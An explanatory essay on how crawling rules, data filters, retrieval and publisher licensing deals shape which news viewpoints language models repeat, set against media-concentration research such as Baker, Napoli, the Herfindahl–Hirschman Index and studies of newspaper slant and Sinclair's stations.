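# Licensed and filtered text, and the viewpoints language models inherit

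## How published text reaches a model's answers

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain in *Language Models* that the idea is decades old. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude learned to do this from a corpus, the body of text on which a company trains a model. Most of that text is other people's writing. Many chatbots also look things up while they answer. AI companies therefore choose text both when they assemble the corpus and when they decide which sources the model may consult for a reply. They sign licensing deals with some publishers, run automatic filters over the web and judge which sources deserve trust. These choices affect how often a chatbot is right and whose account of events it repeats.

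To distinguish the two occasions, suppose a regional newspaper posts a 700-word article on its website about 1,200 workers at a parcel depot who have gone on strike over pay.

### From the web page to the corpus

The publisher first chooses whether to put the article behind a paywall or leave it open and state who may collect it. Publishers usually state this in robots.txt, a small file on a website that lists which pages crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) should leave alone. OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, to gather text for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, to find pages for ChatGPT's search answers. The publisher can allow either one and refuse the other.

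So far, publishers that didn't want their text used for training have had to list each company's crawler by name. On October 30, 2026, Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that a single robots.txt entry apply to all of these crawlers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI plan to support the signal, and OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to do so "in the coming months". The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes such standards, has not endorsed the draft, but Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks adoption by the four largest providers might make it a standard in practice.

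An entry in robots.txt, whatever its form, is a request. *aipref update*, by a co-author of the Task Force's drafts on the subject, points out that preferences cannot force a crawler to comply. To enforce them, a publisher has to block the crawler at the network level. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites the analytics firm ScalePost, which counted about a billion requests in 30 days from the four companies' crawlers to more than 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. This low share need not mean neglect, because it still amounts to 1.5 million requests, or roughly a thousand a day for each property, and a crawler that has fetched the file once can apply it to every page on the site. The figure doesn't show whether the crawlers then complied with the file.

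A larger gap is that AI companies can use pages collected by another organization's crawler. Common Crawl, which has been collecting web pages since 2008, held around 250 billion of them by November 2023 and was adding three to five billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). If Common Crawl has a copy of the strike report, a model's developers can take it from there, and the newspaper's rule against GPTBot does not stop them. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive, whom Abu-Fadel quotes, criticizes the new signal because the four companies have not promised to avoid Common Crawl or text that third parties have scraped.

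A raw crawl contains a lot of spam, menus and repetition, so developers next apply quality filters, the rules or classifiers that determine which web documents enter a corpus. Albalak and colleagues break every such method into two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to make a decision, for instance by keeping only documents that score above 0.9. The number can be as crude as whether the text has more than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), or it can be the estimated likelihood that the document is a Wikipedia article. In the second case, somebody has chosen Wikipedia as an example of good writing, and a program measures how closely the strike report resembles it.

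The filters discard most of the text collected. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes pretraining text taken mostly from Common Crawl. Simple rules removed 76% of the pool, and a check for English removed another 2.5%. One rule dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, and another cut lines with too many digits. A 700-word news report would probably pass the filters, but a table of pay rates inside it might not.

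The people who design a text filter often work outside the company that trains the model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a model whose training mix contained about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from web data. Its developers did no filtering of their own and relied on the filters that other teams had built into the datasets, so those teams' ideas of quality influenced what the model learned.

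Developers also delete near-copies, which matters particularly for news. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a suite of English-French models, reports that this step alone removed 80% of its English web text. If two hundred sites reprinted a news agency's report on the strike, the corpus may keep only one copy, whereas separate reports by two journalists would both remain.

The developers then mix the documents that pass the filter, setting how often the model trains on each one. As Albalak and colleagues note, developers very commonly do this by class, giving all web pages one weight and all books another. Practice varies a good deal. The *OPEN-1B* team weighted each source by its size on disk and used no document twice. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deliberate repetition of "verified, high-value data", and the *Gaperon* team raised the share of higher-quality text as training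 went on. A newspaper whose articles fall into a class that the AI company's staff chose to favour has more influence on the model than its word count would suggest.

The model begins to learn in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it works through the corpus and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers it computes with, to make the correct tokens a little more probable. A model can memorise passages, especially ones that recur, but the weights do not store the strike report as a file. A single article hardly shifts the weights, but a pattern across thousands of articles can, such as which people reporters quote when they cover strikes.

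### Post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into the assistant people talk to by training it on a smaller set of chosen examples and on preferences between answers. The AI company decides nearly everything at this stage. A report on a strike at a depot might appear in a training exercise, paired with a good summary for the model to imitate, but more likely it plays no part. The preferences of the company's raters can still affect how the model answers questions about the strike. If they prefer answers that give both the employer's position and the union's, the model will tend to give both, provided it has learned or can find something of each.

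Outsiders have limited knowledge of this stage and of much of data selection. Albalak and colleagues observe that few organisations can afford extensive research on data selection and that many of those do not share their findings. Detailed evidence about what goes into a model therefore comes largely from open projects such as Olmo 3, and it may not apply to the commercial models that most people use.

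### Retrieval

If a reader asks a chatbot about a strike that began after the model's training ended, the model's weights contain no information about it. The web consultant Martin Alderson told Digiday, in *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing, and why do publishers say it matters*, that what a model has learned tends to be up to six months out of date. So the system uses retrieval, also called grounding. When the question arrives, the system turns it into a search, selects some pages, and gives their text to the model along with the question, and the model bases its answer on that text. Search Engine Journal, reporting on a Microsoft blog post, adds that such a system may search again after seeing its first results and combine several sources, and that mistakes in the early steps compound in the later ones.

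More people have a hand in this route. The AI company or its search supplier ranks the pages. The user's wording steers the search. The publisher has a say through robots.txt, but how much of one depends on the company, because each company has drawn the line between training and retrieval in its own place:

| Company | What the newspaper can choose |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate settings for training and for search answers. If the site allows both, one crawl may serve both. |
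| Microsoft | From February 1, 2027, separate preferences for training and for grounding. A further setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products only. |
| Google | One setting, Google-Extended, covers training Gemini and grounding Gemini's answers together. It does not reach AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI answers inside Google Search. |

*Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the Microsoft terms, and *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Google terms. The two companies will still differ under the new shared signal, because at Google it will also cover grounding in Gemini, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). A newspaper that uses the signal to keep the strike report out of training will therefore also drop out of Gemini's grounded answers,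 while Microsoft's Copilot can still cite the report. Cooper finds it notable that the signal has no counterpart for search, since its backers include the two companies that run almost the entire web search market. The Task Force's working group has more or less agreed on what "training" and "search" mean but is still arguing over grounding.

Published text can also reach an answer when a user's question sends ChatGPT to a particular page. ChatGPT visits the page under the name ChatGPT-User, and OpenAI warns publishers that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to such visits because a person started them. PPC Land reports in *openai revises chatgpt crawler documentation with significant policy changes* that on December 9, 2025, OpenAI removed language from its documentation suggesting that the rules did apply.

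### Training licences and display licences

Robots.txt only lets publishers refuse access to their text, but they can also sell access through licences. A training licence permits an AI company to train a model on the text. A display licence permits it to retrieve the text, summarise it and show it in answers; the trade press mostly calls these grounding deals. Digiday reports that training deals typically pay a lump sum or a fixed fee over some years. Display deals pay by use, which can mean by query, by crawl or through a share of advertising revenue. Aaron Rubin, a licensing lawyer whom Digiday interviewed, identifies a display deal by whether the publisher's content appears in the output with a citation and a link. By 2025 the market was moving towards display deals, partly because few publishers could command a large sum for training and partly because AI companies had come to value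 training text less.

A display licence need not change a model's weights. If a newspaper has sold one, the system can fetch the newspaper's report on a strike and give it to the model along with the user's question, and the model's weights stay the same. If the contract lapses and the company removes the newspaper from its index, the model answers the next question without the report. But what a model learned by training on a newspaper's archive stays in its weights after the contract ends, unless the company retrains it.

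A contract may allow an AI company both to display a publisher's text and to train on it. Valerie de Naeyer of the publisher DPG Media told Digiday that some deals may have a training component for older material. A publisher may also have sold display rights to a company that already trained on its pages years ago, through Common Crawl. A reported deal between a publisher and an AI company is therefore weak evidence of what is in the model. Researchers need separate evidence about retrieval, such as whether a chatbot cites publishers it has deals with more often than other outlets, and about training, such as whether a filter removes most local newspapers.

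### Two accurate reports of one strike

Suppose two reporters went to the depot. The first used the employer's figures and reported that the company has offered a 9% rise over three years, that average pay is $24 an hour, and that the strike is holding up 40,000 parcels a day. He added that the operations director regrets the disruption to customers. The second spent the morning at the gate and reported that a sorter with eleven years' service says her rent has gone up faster than her wages, that December shifts ran to sixty hours a week, and that the depot logged 84 injuries last year. Both reporters counted 1,200 strikers, and every statement in both reports is true.

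Reliability is how regularly an outlet's checkable statements turn out to be true, and what the outlet does when they are not. The two reporters are equally reliable. They differ in framing, which is the choice of what to stress, whom to quote and which words to use. One writes of "disruption" and the other of "sixty hours". Each report also has a viewpoint, meaning either a position on a contested question or the social standpoint from which someone writes. Even if neither reporter takes a side on the pay claim, each report has a viewpoint because one reporter looks at the strike from the manager's office and the other from the gate.

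If a fact-checker split each report into separate statements and compared them with the payroll, the injury log and the interview recordings, both reports would score 100%. Suppose a corpus contains only strike reports of these two kinds, with a share *p* from the office and the rest from the gate. Its average accuracy is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1, which equals 1 whatever *p* is, even if nothing comes from the gate. A model that had only the office reports could answer truthfully that the strike delayed 40,000 parcels a day, but it would have no information about the injuries. Retrieval can produce the same answer if the first newspaper has sold a display licence and the second blocks crawlers.

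Marking the first report down for leaving out 84 injuries would be a test of balance. The tester would need a list of what a complete report contains, and someone would have to judge what belongs on it, because the employer and the union would draw up different lists. The objection that omission misleads, and that a proper test of accuracy would therefore count it, still has some merit.

Filtering for reliability still has benefits. Suppose the corpus also contains an anonymous post falsely claiming that the employer has hired armed guards. If the three texts have equal shares, two thirds of the corpus is accurate. An AI company that keeps only outlets with a good reliability rating will drop the post, which improves every model trained on the result. But if the report from the gate appeared in a union newsletter that no rating organisation has ever scored, the filter will remove that too.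 The accurate share rises from two thirds to the whole corpus, but only one of the two standpoints from which the strike was truthfully reported remains. The gain and the loss look about the same size in this invented example, but in a real corpus either could be much larger. Assessing an actual filter, licence or rating therefore means asking how much truthfulness it adds, how much range it removes, and who judged which texts were reliable.

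## How media scholars measure concentration and pluralism

To judge how much a filter or licence narrows the range of viewpoints in a text collection, researchers need a way to measure that range. Scholars of law, communication and economics have developed several measures, mostly to help governments decide who may own newspapers and broadcasting stations. Some scholars count owners, some count the kinds of programme or opinion on offer, and some look at what audiences read and watch. They also disagree about why concentration would be bad.

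### Baker's case for many owners

The American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker argued in *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2007), and again in *Viewpoint diversity and media ownership*, that a democracy should spread media ownership as widely as it can. He begins from the premise that a democracy shares political power widely and roughly equally, which is why each citizen has one vote. But people form their opinions before they vote, largely by hearing what others say. Baker therefore applies the premise to communicative power, the power to put views before the public and shape its opinion. People exercise most of that power through the media, and whoever owns an outlet ultimately controls it.

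*Media concentration and democracy*, a review of the book, notes that Baker rests this argument on normative appeal and concedes that it has no empirical support. The argument doesn't require owners to behave badly or the market to be inefficient. Suppose two newspapers merge, save money on printing and leave their prices alone. A competition authority that looks only at prices has no reason to object. Baker (2002), in *Media Concentration*, complained that American regulators had come to reason this way and had dropped their older concern with democracy. For Baker, the merger has a drawback whatever happens to prices, because fewer people now decide what newspapers publish. He treats this as a proper reason to oppose a merger, though other reasons may outweigh it.

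The step from equal voice to ownership looks weak, because if a city goes from 50 station owners to 51, nearly all its residents still own no station. Baker accepts that mass media need a few speakers with large audiences, and his more modest practical goal is that everyone should be able to find an outlet that speaks for her or to her concerns. A single company with several different outlets might meet that goal.

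Baker's argument that dispersed ownership is a safeguard is harder to answer. An owner who controls much of a country's media can turn that control into political power, as Baker says Silvio Berlusconi did in Italy. With more owners, more people can decide to investigate an official, and anyone who wants to corrupt the press has more people to corrupt. Dispersal also reduces the conflicts of interest that arise when a news company belongs to a conglomerate. Baker compares media policy to the design of nuclear power plants, where a clean record doesn't justify taking an unnecessary risk of disaster. He also argues that dispersed owners are more likely to include people who will put good journalism ahead of maximizing profit.

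### Sources, content and exposure

*Deconstructing the diversity principle* (Napoli, 1999) divides diversity into variety in who publishes (source diversity), in what they say (content diversity) and in what people encounter (exposure diversity), so that researchers can measure each separately. In the parcel depot strike, a town with three separately owned newspapers has some source diversity, but if all three reporters work from the employer's figures, their coverage has little content diversity. If a fourth newspaper sends a reporter to the depot gate and 2% of residents read it, content diversity rises but most people's exposure stays the same.

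Governments have mostly regulated supply, assuming that different owners will publish different things and that audiences will then come across them. *Exposure diversity as a new cultural policy objective in the digital age* questions both assumptions. Napoli (2011), in *Exposure Diversity Reconsidered*, argued that with so many outlets available, what people consume now matters more than what is on offer. He also asked whether a government should intervene if people choose a few sources that suit their tastes.

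Scholars also distinguish external from internal pluralism. External pluralism is diversity across outlets, each of which may be partisan. American newspapers have lost most of this diversity. Baker reports that 689 cities and towns had competing daily papers in 1910, 181 in 1940 and 14 in 2002. Internal pluralism is diversity of views within one outlet or service. European countries typically required it of their national public broadcasters, often in their constitutions. Baker prefers many owners, but he accepts that the law may require different voices inside an outlet that aims to speak to a whole society.

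### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each supplier's percentage share of the market and add up the squares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Squaring and adding the shares of four outlets with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the audience gives an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopolist scores 10,000, and a hundred outlets of equal size score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal outlets that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. Because the shares are squared, the largest outlet accounts for more than half the total.

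Before computing the index, a researcher has to decide who counts as a supplier. If one company owns both the 30% outlet and the 10% outlet, the index by owner is 40² + 40² + 20² = 3,600, and counting by title misses the common ownership. Counting businesses can mislead too. According to Baker, twelve American cities in 2002 had newspapers that had independent editors but operated as a single business. An index by business would show less competition there than an index by newsroom.

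The index also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the market. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) reports that three companies own 40% of the local television stations in the United States that produce news, and operate in more than 80% of local markets. Federal rules generally stop each of them from owning more than one of the top four stations in a market. Suppose 100 towns have four equal stations each, all separately owned, so that each town scores 2,500. If one company buys a single station in every town, each town still scores 2,500, but the index for the whole country rises from 25 to about 644.

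Counting by outlet also misses shared copy. Suppose each of the four outlets in the first example takes 60% of its news from the same agency. If shares are counted by who wrote the text, the agency has 60% and the outlets' own reporters have 16%, 12%, 8% and 4%, so the index is 4,080.

Even a count of authors would not measure how similar their work is. Berry and Waldfogel studied 243 American radio markets in *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting*. After a 1996 law relaxed the limits on local ownership, companies bought up stations quickly. Between 1993 and 1997 the average concentration index in major markets rose by almost 65%, yet the variety of programming increased. They attribute this to owners spreading their stations across different formats, which leaves fewer gaps for newcomers. Radio formats are a poor proxy for viewpoints, since an extra jazz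 station adds nothing to the debate about a strike, but the result shows that the index and variety can rise together.

### Why a monopolist may offer more variety

In a 1952 article about radio, the economist Peter Steiner gave a theoretical reason to expect this. Spitzer's *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves* applies Steiner's approach to the political slant of television news. Spitzer imagines a town with three stations and 1,000 viewers, of whom 700 prefer Moderate news, 150 Liberal and 150 Conservative. Viewers watch for ten hours a month if at least one station offers their preferred kind. They spend nine of those hours on that kind, divided equally among the stations that offer it, and one hour sampling others. If no station offers it, they don't watch.

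With three rival owners, all three stations broadcast Moderate news, and each gets a third of 7,000 viewer-hours, or about 2,333. An owner who switched to Conservative news would get 2,050 hours (1,350 from Conservatives and 700 from curious Moderates), so nobody switches.

A company that owns two of the three stations gets about 4,667 hours if both carry Moderate news. If it switches one to Liberal news, that station gets 2,050 hours and the other gets 3,225, because the other splits the Moderates with the remaining rival and picks up a few Liberals who sample its news. The total is 5,275, so the company switches. The owner of a single station would lose his Moderate viewers to competitors by switching, but the joint owner keeps half of them. A company that owns all three stations has no competitors and does best by serving everyone.

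| Owners of the three stations | News on offer | Viewers served |
|---|---|---|
| Three rivals | Moderate on all three | 700 |
| One company with two stations, and one rival | Moderate on two, Liberal or Conservative on the third | 850 |
| One company | One station for each taste | 1,000 |

The result depends on the number of stations and on viewers' habits. With a fourth rival station, each would get only 1,750 hours from Moderate news, and one of them would gain by serving a minority even without a merger. Spitzer also finds that if viewers will watch a lot of second-choice news, the merged company may stop showing news on one of its stations. Cunningham and Alexander (2002), in *A Theory of Broadcast Media Concentration and Commercial Advertising*, call Steiner's conditions restrictive and cite later work by Jack Beebe, who found that the best market structure depends on what viewers want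 and how many channels there are. Spitzer's article recommends a presumption in favour of mergers in small markets. It grew out of his consulting for the American broadcasters' association, but the association did not pay for the article, and he expected the association to disagree with parts of it.

Baker could accept every number in the table and still object that, in the bottom row, one company gave Liberals and Conservatives their stations and can take them away.

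### Do owners or readers set the slant?

Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn tested whether mergers narrow opinion by classifying newspapers' editorials on Supreme Court decisions before and after five mergers, and found no systematic loss of diversity. Baker replied that the study was irrelevant because his reasons for opposing mergers do not depend on the number of viewpoints. That is a fair defence of his own position, but it doesn't help a regulator who justified ownership limits by saying that fewer owners mean fewer viewpoints.

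*What Drives Media Slant* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) is the largest test of that premise for newspapers, covering 433 American dailies with 74% of the country's daily circulation. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched the record of speeches in Congress in 2005 and picked 1,000 short phrases that one party used much more than the other. For example, Republicans called the federal tax on inheritances the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats called it the "death tax" 35 times and the "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted the phrases in each newspaper's news coverage and estimated what kind of member of Congress its language most resembled. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the more conservative Washington Times used it 1.3 times as often. Both phrases name the same tax, so the method measures framing. It ranks newspapers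 against each other but doesn't show which of them is neutral.

Gentzkow and Shapiro compared newspapers within the same state and estimated that readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained 4%, which they could not distinguish from zero. The slant of newspapers with the same owner had a correlation of 0.29, but this fell to 0.09 after allowing for the state and the local vote, since chains tend to own newspapers in similar places. To check whether newspapers were shaping their readers' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance, which newspapers hardly affect, to predict local politics, and they still found the link between readers' politics and slant. They also found that owners have a strong financial reason to follow their readers, estimating that a typical newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit by moving one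 standard deviation from its most profitable slant.

These percentages are rough. By the economists' benchmark, about 63% of the measured variation between newspapers is noise. They also excluded Associated Press stories, so the result doesn't include the similarity that comes from shared agency copy. And they point to a case where owners did matter, in which newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the 1996 telecommunications law covered it more favourably.

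Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, collected transcripts from 743 American television stations between June and December 2017, about 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes each. In September of that year Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner with a conservative reputation, bought a smaller company's stations, ten of which produced their own news. Martin and McCrain compared how coverage changed at those ten stations with how it changed at other stations in the same markets. This comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between stations and of events that affected every newsroom, such as that autumn's hurricanes.

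After the purchase, the share of time spent on national politics rose by about three percentage points, an increase of roughly a quarter, and the share spent on local politics fell by about one and a half points. A phrase-based measure of slant like Gentzkow and Shapiro's moved right by about one standard deviation of the differences between stations. The stations lost around 600 households per programme relative to their rivals, a change too small to tell apart from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 700. So it is hard to argue that Sinclair was giving local audiences what they wanted. Cost may explain part of the change, because one studio can supply national stories to every station. Sinclair's stations also increased their coverage of scandals around President Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have had reason to avoid.

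The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gentzkow and Shapiro asked how much of the variation among hundreds of newspapers owners account for, and one forceful owner can transform its own outlets without accounting for much of that variation. However, they also looked at three changes of newspaper ownership and saw no clear movement towards the new owner's average. Local television also bundles politics with weather and sport, so viewers have less reason to leave over politics.

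Martin and colleagues then checked whether Sinclair was typical, using 216 purchases by three conglomerates. Sinclair cut coverage of local events and politicians by around 10%, Nexstar raised it by a similar amount, and Gray made no significant difference. Yet a concentration index would change in the same way whichever of the three bought a given station. Consolidation can therefore reduce or increase local coverage depending on the buyer, and researchers have to examine the content to find out which.

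### One assistant, many sources

Researchers can apply the concentration index to chatbots with little trouble if they specify which shares they are measuring. These could be each company's share of chatbot users, each outlet's share of the links in retrieved answers, or each publisher's share of the tokens in a corpus. Counting links gives a source that supplied one date the same weight as one that supplied the whole argument. Token shares depend on how often the model trained on each text and on whether developers have already deleted near-copies, which reduces the news agencies' share. Neither link shares nor token shares show which views the answers contain.

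Napoli's categories help more here. Source diversity describes the documents in a corpus or the pages a system retrieves, and content diversity describes the positions that appear in its answers. For someone who reads the answer and opens none of the links, exposure is limited to what the answer contains. A chatbot could retrieve coverage of the strike from twelve newspapers and still tell every user only about the delayed parcels. *Diversity of exposure in social media markets* describes a similar gap on social media, where a platform hosts a wide range of voices but its curation can narrow what each user sees.

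The methods for measuring slant should also work for language models. A researcher could count partisan phrases in thousands of answers, or copy Martin and McCrain's design by asking an assistant the same questions before and after a display licence begins and comparing it with an assistant that has no such licence. This comparison would test the effect of retrieval. Testing the effect of training on a publisher's archive would require two models that differ only in whether their training data included it.

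Steiner's logic is less reassuring for an assistant than for a television company. A company that serves everyone has a commercial reason to please each group, and a chatbot can do so without buying another station. But it might please them by giving managers the office version of the strike and sorters the gate version. Its answers would then look diverse overall, even though each user saw only one viewpoint.

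An assistant could instead supply internal pluralism, and many people would probably benefit. Readers of a single newspaper get a single framing, and Gentzkow and Shapiro note that virtually all local newspaper markets in the United States are monopolies. Sinclair's viewers mostly kept watching when their stations' news changed, which suggests that people compare outlets less than the theory of competing outlets assumes. A chatbot that retrieves both reports of the strike can include the 40,000 delayed parcels and the 84 injuries in one answer, for a reader who would never have bought the second newspaper.

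Such a reader loses the chance to notice how the reports differ. Someone who sees the injuries reported in one newspaper but not the other learns something about both newsrooms. In a blended answer, the system has already chosen what to include, possibly by a crude rule. If three of four outlets reported from the office and the assistant keeps only points that at least two sources make, the answer will leave out the injuries, even though the system retrieved them. Links let readers check this, but only if they open them.

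Baker's argument about safeguards applies more strongly to an assistant than to a newspaper. An editor who buries a story affects only that newspaper's readers, and another newspaper may run it. A company that changes how its assistant weighs sources changes the answers for all its users at once, and a past record of balanced answers doesn't prevent this. The gain in internal pluralism seems most likely for people who had relied on one outlet, while the loss falls mainly on those who used to read several.

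## The licensing deals between AI companies and publishers

An assistant can combine only the sources its maker can access, and since 2023 AI companies have paid for some of that access. The British trade publication Press Gazette tracks the deals, along with lawsuits from publishers that would not sign or could not agree on a price. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) listed more than 40 deals as of November 26, 2026, though its editors warn that in most cases at least one party has not confirmed the terms.

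### Who has signed

OpenAI began in July 2023 by licensing the archive of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, back to 1985 for training. In December it signed a deal with Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild, Welt, Politico and Business Insider. The deal let ChatGPT summarise the group's articles, including paywalled ones, and let OpenAI train on them. Over the next sixteen months OpenAI added Le Monde, Spain's Prisa, the Financial Times, News Corp, Vox Media, The Atlantic, Time, Condé Nast, Hearst, Axios, the Nordic group Schibsted, the Guardian and The Washington Post, among others.

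Other AI companies followed with their own deals. Google licensed a live feed from AP for Gemini in January 2025, Mistral licensed Agence France-Presse's output, and Amazon signed a deal with The New York Times. Meta (2025) announced deals with a group of publishers that included CNN, Fox News, USA Today and Le Monde. By July 27, 2026, its list also included News Corp, Prisa, Le Figaro, Süddeutsche Zeitung and Newsmax.

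In November 2026, Jessica Davies of Digiday reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Condé Nast's departing chief executive had told an internal meeting about a multi-year contract with Meta. On the same day, Apple announced partnerships to put past and current reporting into the answers of Siri AI, its new assistant. The partnerships involve more than 20 organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

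The third deal, again with AP, was Anthropic's first with a news publisher. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that as recently as August, media executives said Anthropic had no plans for licences. It believed that fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, covered its use of publishers' text. Adweek then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had licensed AP data for Claude to show on midterm election night. Ehsan calls this polling data and points out that Adweek's report does not mention race calls, results or the archive, but a Chinese account of the same story, IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), describes it as live results. Neither party has disclosed the deal's price or length.

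The Associated Press (AP) has now licensed content to OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic. In *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, its chief revenue officer calls the agency "the backbone of the information ecosystem". This is a sales pitch, but it fairly describes AP's place in these deals. Other publishers also supply more than one AI company. Apple's announcement names 21 publishers, at least eight of which had already signed with OpenAI. Somebody who asks Siri for a second opinion on what ChatGPT said may get an answer based on the same reporters' work. Each assistant's list of sources has grown, but the lists overlap, so external pluralism between assistants has grown by less.

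### What the contracts pay for

Only a few deals have figures attached, and most of those come from the press:

| Deal | Reported money | Length | What the AI company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | More than $250m in total | Five years | Use content from the group's main titles in its models; Press Gazette does not separate training from display |
| News Corp and Meta, March 2026 | Up to $50m a year | At least three years | Use the archive of American and British titles, and retrieve new articles |
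| The New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | $20m to $25m a year | Several years | Train its models, and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa |
| Informa and Microsoft, May 2024 | Over $10m at first, then three annual payments | About four years | Use academic content to improve its AI systems, with limits on verbatim extracts |

The payment figures in the first three rows come from The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, so in two cases the newspaper was reporting on its own parent. If the figures are right, News Corp receives up to $100 million a year from the two AI companies together. Ehsan gives News Corp's revenue for the latest quarter as $2.28 billion. At that rate, licensing brings in about 1% of its revenue, even though it holds the largest contract on record. Smaller publishers can expect much less. The magazine company Future told investors that its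 OpenAI deal was "not financially material".

How an AI company pays publishers may matter more for the range of viewpoints than how much it pays. People Inc., which publishes People and Investopedia, has a contract with Meta that one of its executives described to Digiday as "all-you-can-eat". Once Meta has paid the flat fee, using another People Inc. article costs it nothing, so it has a reason to rely on the publishers it has already signed. Amazon pays Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express in Britain, according to use, so it has a reason to prefer a free source with roughly the same information. Neither arrangement gives the AI company a financial reason to look for the newspaper that sent a reporter to the scene.

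### From archives to live answers

The market has moved from training towards display, as two of Le Monde's deals show. Its March 2024 deal with OpenAI covered summaries in ChatGPT and allowed its articles to be used in training. Its May 2025 deal with the search company Perplexity covers answers with links, but not training. The Washington Post's agreement with OpenAI, made in April 2025, permits the display of summaries, quotes and links. Apple's partnerships concern Siri's answers to questions.

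One likely reason is that the AI companies already had much of the older text. When the British parenting site Mumsnet offered OpenAI a licence to its six billion words, its founder says, OpenAI replied that it preferred "datasets that are not easily accessible online". An AI company that has already crawled a site may see little point in paying for the same pages unless a court makes it. The risk of such a ruling gave archives some value as insurance. A professor told AP in 2023 that OpenAI could keep using AP's text even if it lost other lawsuits and had to delete what it had taken. Press Gazette reported that OpenAI was then offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year for training rights.

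The shift is only partial. Amazon's deals with The New York Times and Reach both extend to its models, and News Corp sold Meta its archive along with its new articles. Because the contracts are secret, it can be hard to tell which kind of deal a publisher has made. Meta describes its partnerships as a source of "real-time content" for its assistant, which would be a display licence, while Davies writes that Meta signed the first seven to incorporate the publishers' content into its language model, Llama, which would be a training licence.

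### The reported offer of priority placement

In May 2024 Adweek reported that OpenAI was offering its partners payment and a better position than other publishers would get. The report was based on a leaked slide deck for OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program and on interviews with people in the industry. According to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI's Strategy for Publisher Partnerships Unveiled in Leaked Deck*, members would receive "priority placement", more prominent links and "richer brand expression" in chats. OpenAI would pay them a guaranteed sum for access to their back catalogue, and a variable sum that depended on how many users engaged with the content that ChatGPT displayed or linked to.

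OpenAI replied that the report "contains a number of mischaracterizations and outdated information", according to The Verge's *From ChatGPT to Gemini*. OpenAI did not identify the errors, so the central question remains open. The deck is also a sales document, and the product may never have worked as described. Researchers can measure whether ChatGPT does cite partners more often by examining its answers.

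If OpenAI did build what the deck describes, and two newspapers reported the depot strike equally accurately, the one with a contract would appear first. How much readers saw of each paper would depend partly on a negotiation between two companies. The variable payment would add to the problem by giving publishers a strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since they earn more when it makes them more visible. The Decoder, a German technology site, objected to an earlier step, in which OpenAI decided which outlets count as "high quality" at all, using criteria it had not explained. Few people mind that supermarkets sell shelf space, but news is different, mainly because the person asking can't see that a deal affected which outlets appeared.

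### Who has no deal

Local newspapers mostly enter these deals through their owners. Apple's partners include The Arizona Republic, The Detroit News, The Indianapolis Star and The Tennessean, all under a single entry, USA Today Co. Hearst's contract with OpenAI covers 40 newspapers. The lists therefore contain many fewer owners than titles. An independent regional paper has no parent company to sign for it and is too small for an AI company to approach, though it may be able to join a collective licence. ProRata, a small company, has the widest portfolio, with agreements covering almost 1,500 publications, but its search box appears on about 150 of those publications' own websites. OpenAI has supported local news in other ways, such as paying for Axios to open newsrooms in four American cities.

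American publishers dominate the licensing deals. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. That describes its European deals better than its American ones, since Press Gazette lists about ten news partners in the United States. If OpenAI signs only one publisher in a small country, the licensed news ChatGPT gets from that country reflects one newsroom's framing. In France, OpenAI has a deal with Le Monde, while Meta has deals with both Le Monde and its conservative rival, Le Figaro.

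Publishers in some countries have no licensing deals. Denmark's publishers bargain as a single body. It has not reached an agreement with OpenAI, and in February 2026 it announced a lawsuit against the company. Indian publishers complained in a January 2025 court filing that OpenAI had made deals abroad but none in India. As of May 2026, Press Gazette's list named no African publisher among those that had signed deals.

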